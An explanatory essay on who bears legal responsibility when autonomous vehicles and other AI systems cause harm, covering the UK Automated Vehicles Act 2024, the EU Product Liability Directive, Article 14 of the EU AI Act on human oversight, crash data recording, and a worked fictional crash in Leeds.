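If a robot's makers let it work unsupervised and it injures someone, somebody should pay for the harm, and perhaps somebody deserves punishment. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that with some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that they cannot fairly bear moral or legal responsibility for behaviour they do not control. Society could stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas cannot bridge.

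The argument is stronger for single actions than for the decision to release a machine. A company cannot predict which pedestrian its car will fail to recognise, but it can measure how often the car fails and in what conditions. It then has months to decide whether the car is good enough for public roads, and it fully controls that decision.

The main reply to Matthias is that the law can assign responsibility in advance, without finding anyone at fault. In Britain, anyone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper or unpredictable the tiger. A legislature can likewise make one company responsible for paying for a driverless car's mistakes, correcting them and answering questions about them. The company knows these terms beforehand and can stay out of the business if it does not accept them.

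Compensation, however, is not the same as blame. A bereaved family may want an explanation, an apology or a punishment, and an insurer's cheque provides none of these. But if everyone involved was careful and the car still made a mistake, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as in some accidents between human drivers. The law fails more seriously if it lets careless or dishonest people escape blame, or if it concentrates blame on whoever was nearest, as arguably happened when prosecutors in the Tempe case charged only the operator.

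### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which Parliament passed that May, a car is self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and conditions. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Uber's test car would not have qualified, because it relied on an operator to watch the road. A company therefore cannot get a car approved as self-driving while counting on the person behind the wheel to catch the car's errors.

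The transport secretary must set the safety standard in a statement of principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must aim for automated cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. According to a ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft covers vehicle control, response to hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The government decided against a separate principle on explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The omission is defensible because testers can judge how a car behaves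 without being able to explain its software, but it makes good records more important after a crash.

It isn't obvious how the standard would apply to a car that is safer than good drivers overall but worse at one task, as Waymo's cars apparently were around school buses. Each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the car may drive itself, so the transport secretary could deal with this by restricting them.

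Each authorised car must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping it up to the standard. If the car can travel without anyone ready to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. One company could presumably do both jobs. Using a car with nobody in control and without this oversight is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

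Many driving offences depend partly on what the driver knew or intended, which makes little sense for software. The Act therefore defines a "traffic infraction" as anything the car does that would be an offence if a person were in control, assuming that nobody can prove anything about that person's state of mind. This lets regulators act against the company without deciding what its software "knew".

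### The person in the seat

Some cars will drive themselves only part of the time, perhaps on motorways, with a person called the "user-in-charge" in the driving seat. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. They can still be guilty of leaving the car illegally parked, failing to pay a toll, or tampering with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it shouldn't.

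When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a "transition demand". The transport secretary must make rules to ensure, as far as practicable, that:

- anyone who may legally use the car can perceive the demand, including disabled people;
- they have long enough to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely in the meantime;
- it alerts them again when the time runs out;
- it copes safely if they do not respond.

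The Act does not set a number of seconds, but it effectively requires the car to give a person more time than they need to take over. If some users take 12 seconds to put down a book and understand the traffic, the car can hand over only for events it foresees at least 12 seconds ahead, such as the end of the motorway. If a child runs into the road, the car has to respond by itself.

A person who sleeps through the car's demand to take over loses the protection when the time runs out, unless the harm results from the car's failure to cope safely. Someone who takes over just before a crash is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier, if they then drive to the standard of a careful and competent driver. This is a good safeguard against a moral crumple zone, because the company cannot shift the blame by handing over control a second before impact.

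### Honesty, sanctions and inspectors

Some of the Act's most severe penalties are for dishonesty. A company commits an offence if it gives the transport secretary false or misleading safety information, or withholds required information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. This rises to 14 years if a dangerous incident later kills or seriously injures someone and accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident. A company can defend itself against the basic offence by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

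Since companies cannot go to prison, the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person is guilty too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it are also guilty. If the paralegal who filed Cruise's first crash report without knowing about the dragging had faced prison, he would have had a strong reason to find out about it. But the Act requires only that nominees consent, so companies might choose someone too junior to get honest answers from the engineers. The regulations should require nominees to be senior.

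The transport secretary can also order a company to correct a problem, compensate road users or pay a fine, and a single traffic infraction is enough to justify any of these. The fine can increase each day the company continues to breach a requirement. In urgent cases, the transport secretary can suspend a car's authorisation on suspicion alone and hear the company's objections afterwards.

Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. They can investigate near misses, demand data and, unless regulations limit this power, interview a witness before the police do. However, they will be civil servants appointed by the transport secretary, who also authorises the cars. Their independence will be hardest to maintain if the government's approval process contributed to a crash.

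### What is in force

Most of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026. The parts on authorising cars, licensing operators, giving safety information, imposing sanctions, protecting the user-in-charge and appointing inspectors had no start dates. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to a parliamentary committee, reports that the full framework is expected by late 2027. The minister cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. The government's consultation on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), closed on 9 September.

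| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Wider offences of tampering with software and fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on advertising cars as "self-driving" or "driverless" | Start on 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, operators, sanctions, protection for users, inspectors | No start date as of June 2026 |

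The advertising date comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The law firm also notes that the permit rules took effect without the section on penalties for breaking permit conditions.

To run a driverless taxi service under a permit, a company needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). If the authority does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends that TfL eventually grant the permits itself. A city has good reason to want more than one chance to object. The Assembly's transport committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads, and it heard evidence of poor coordination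 with emergency services.

As of early September 2026, nobody had used the permit route. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that London's first robotaxis, which run on Wayve's software and carry Uber's customers, legally need a human driver because they have private-hire licences. The new protection for users-in-charge does not cover that driver. If the software made a fatal mistake while the driver was looking away, British prosecutors could treat the driver much as Arizona prosecutors treated the operator in Tempe.

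### One invented crash

In a hypothetical case where the whole Act is in force, a driverless taxi in Leeds goes through a temporary red light at roadworks, hits a cyclist and breaks her pelvis. Northway, a fictional company, developed the software and is the authorised company. Cityride, also fictional, is the licensed operator and insures the taxis. Three months earlier, Northway's engineers had discovered that the software sometimes missed temporary lights in low sun. Northway had a legal duty to report this but did not.

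| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist first? | Cityride's insurer | The car was driving itself |
| Who may have to repay the insurer? | Northway | Its software caused the crash |
| Who can receive a fine or an order to fix the fault? | Northway | The car committed a traffic infraction |
| Who can face prosecution? | Northway, its nominated person and any senior manager who agreed to hide the fault | Northway withheld safety information |
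| Who looks for the causes? | The inspectors | They investigate to prevent further harm |
| Who investigates possible offences? | The police and the transport secretary's officials | They can enforce the law |

The passenger had no part in the driving and has committed no offence.

The insurer's duty to pay comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) lists as already in force. The 2024 Act will extend this duty to authorised cars. The cyclist does not have to show that anyone was careless. If her losses come to £400,000 and a court finds her 25% responsible because she was looking at her phone, she receives £300,000. The insurer can then try to recover the £300,000 from Northway, but the cyclist does not have to wait for the outcome.

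The report Northway failed to make would have revealed a heightened risk of exactly this kind of crash, so prosecutors could charge the aggravated offence. The Act's wording appears to expose the nominated person and complicit managers to that charge as well. If a court convicts Northway of withholding the information, the minister cannot also fine it for the same conduct.

Suppose instead that the taxi had stopped at the light and requested guidance from one of Cityride's remote helpers, who wrongly told it to go. Something similar happened beside the school bus in Austin. Northway would escape sanctions for the infraction only if the sole cause was Cityride's breach of a licensing requirement. An honest mistake by a properly trained helper might not breach any requirement, so Northway would probably still have to answer for the infraction. This is reasonable because Northway decided how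 heavily its software would rely on one person's reply.

In a third version, nobody knew about the fault, and Northway had tested the car as the rules required. The insurer would still pay and the minister could still act against Northway, but probably nobody would be guilty of a crime. Even if the cyclist had died, a conviction for corporate manslaughter would require a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. This absence of criminal responsibility is what remains of Matthias's gap, and it is probably worth accepting, because engineers are more likely to report faults if the law punishes concealment more heavily than honest error. But a company can be honest about a mediocre car, and the public would then depend on the minister's willingness to keep it off the road.

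### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the cyclist could instead claim directly from Northway. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, regardless of fault (Covington, 2025). It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the EU has since corrected (Baird, 2026). Older products stay under the old rules even if they cause harm years later.

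Because software counts as a product, a victim can claim against its developer as well as the carmaker. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects caused by updates they control. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability just by pointing out that the machine learned the behaviour itself.

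Matthias's argument is relevant to one of the defences. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company's own engineers knew does not matter. Northway could hardly rely on this defence, since driving towards temporary lights in low sun would have exposed the fault. The defence is more plausible for a rare failure that no known test would have found. Some countries can exclude it, so the result may depend on where the crash happens.

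The Directive also helps victims who cannot find out how the machine works. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In very complex cases, a claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*).

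Running a red light looks like an obvious malfunction, but late braking is harder to classify because a careful driver might also have braked too late. After a crash like Cruise's in San Francisco, a claimant would probably still need the car's data and an expert to interpret it.

People generally can't bring a claim against a private company directly under a directive until their own country has put it into national law. In September 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished doing so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Another twelve countries, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, had draft laws, and the remaining twelve were less advanced. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older law, which is less clear about whether software counts as a product and makes evidence harder to obtain.

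Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not have to. Most of the Automated Vehicles Act covers only England, Wales and Scotland. A cyclist in Belfast will therefore have a stronger claim against a manufacturer than a cyclist in Leeds, who will have an easier claim against an insurer.

### Article 14 and human oversight

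The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, covers oversight before and during a machine's use. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

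Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval law, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. Military systems are exempt. Article 14 is still the broadest legal attempt so far to define human oversight of AI.

For one kind of system, it requires two people. Remote biometric identification can pick a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose that a system scans 100,000 faces, finds the one wanted person and also produces 10 false matches. Each reviewer wrongly confirms a fifth of the false matches and wrongly rejects a tenth of the true ones. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer has this effect:

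| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, both must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people wrongly confirmed | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of rejecting the wanted person | 10% | 19% |

Requiring two confirmations cuts wrong actions by four-fifths but nearly doubles the risk of failing to act when action is needed. This is worthwhile if a wrong match could lead to an arrest and the wanted person is not about to hurt anyone. The rule requires the reviewers to confirm separately, which matters because the benefit shrinks if the second knows what the first decided. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the most serious harm.

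A car with a second to brake cannot wait for even one person to confirm the decision, and a stop button would be useless. The argument that a machine should never do anything people cannot oversee as it happens is persuasive for a weapon choosing a human target, where holding fire is often possible. It is much less persuasive for emergency braking or a defibrillator's shock, because forbidding the machine to act alone would also cause deaths.

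The references to autonomy and context allow a better interpretation, in which companies give people control over the slower decisions that shape the fast ones. People can decide where a car operates, how fast it goes, whether it must stay still after a collision and when to withdraw a software update. However, a company could call almost any design choice "oversight", and the word would mean as little as "positive human control" did for Patriot. Regulators could prevent this by making companies state the decision window and the review time for each important action, and by letting them count a human veto as a safeguard only if tests showed that people could use it in time.

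Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the duties were delayed partly so that companies would have the necessary technical standards first. That is a fair reason, because Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but not how to test whether they can.

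### The recording that decides who is liable

These laws work only if someone can establish what the machine did. In Britain, the insurer's special duty to pay applies if the car was driving itself. A user-in-charge who claims protection from prosecution must prove that the car was driving itself and that the time for taking over had not run out. If the car issued a ten-second demand at 6:04:10 pm, the user-in-charge is protected if it crashed at 6:04:19 but may be guilty of an offence if it crashed at 6:04:21. Nobody could settle this from memory, and the company has the data. The Act allows regulations that make companies share data with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but it does not mention the user-in-charge. The regulations should give that person access too.

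On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers cars, buses and lorries, and binds only the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring them on the road. UN News (2026) reports that each vehicle must also have a system that records safety information and makes it available for oversight.

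The length of the recording determines how much of a crash investigators can see. A proposal during the drafting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In Tempe, this would have covered the whole period from the first detection of Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, it would have covered most of the event but missed the moment when the woman stepped into the crosswalk, 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the end of the dragging, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

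The choice of what triggers a recording is just as important. Waymo's cars passed school buses illegally without hitting anyone, so a system that saves data only after a collision would have kept no record of these incidents. Investigators also need the messages between a car and its remote helpers, because camera images alone would not show that a helper had given the wrong answer.

A company can still leave out what the recording shows, as Cruise did in its first reports to the federal regulator. Under the British Act, a company that withheld such information could be prosecuted, as could anyone who destroyed it to keep accurate information from the regulator. The EU's presumption of defect gives companies a financial reason to hand over their data, but that doesn't help if the car recorded none. The Directive's introductory text addresses this by treating a product without legally required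 logging equipment as one that breaks mandatory safety rules. A court can then presume the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise without the recording.
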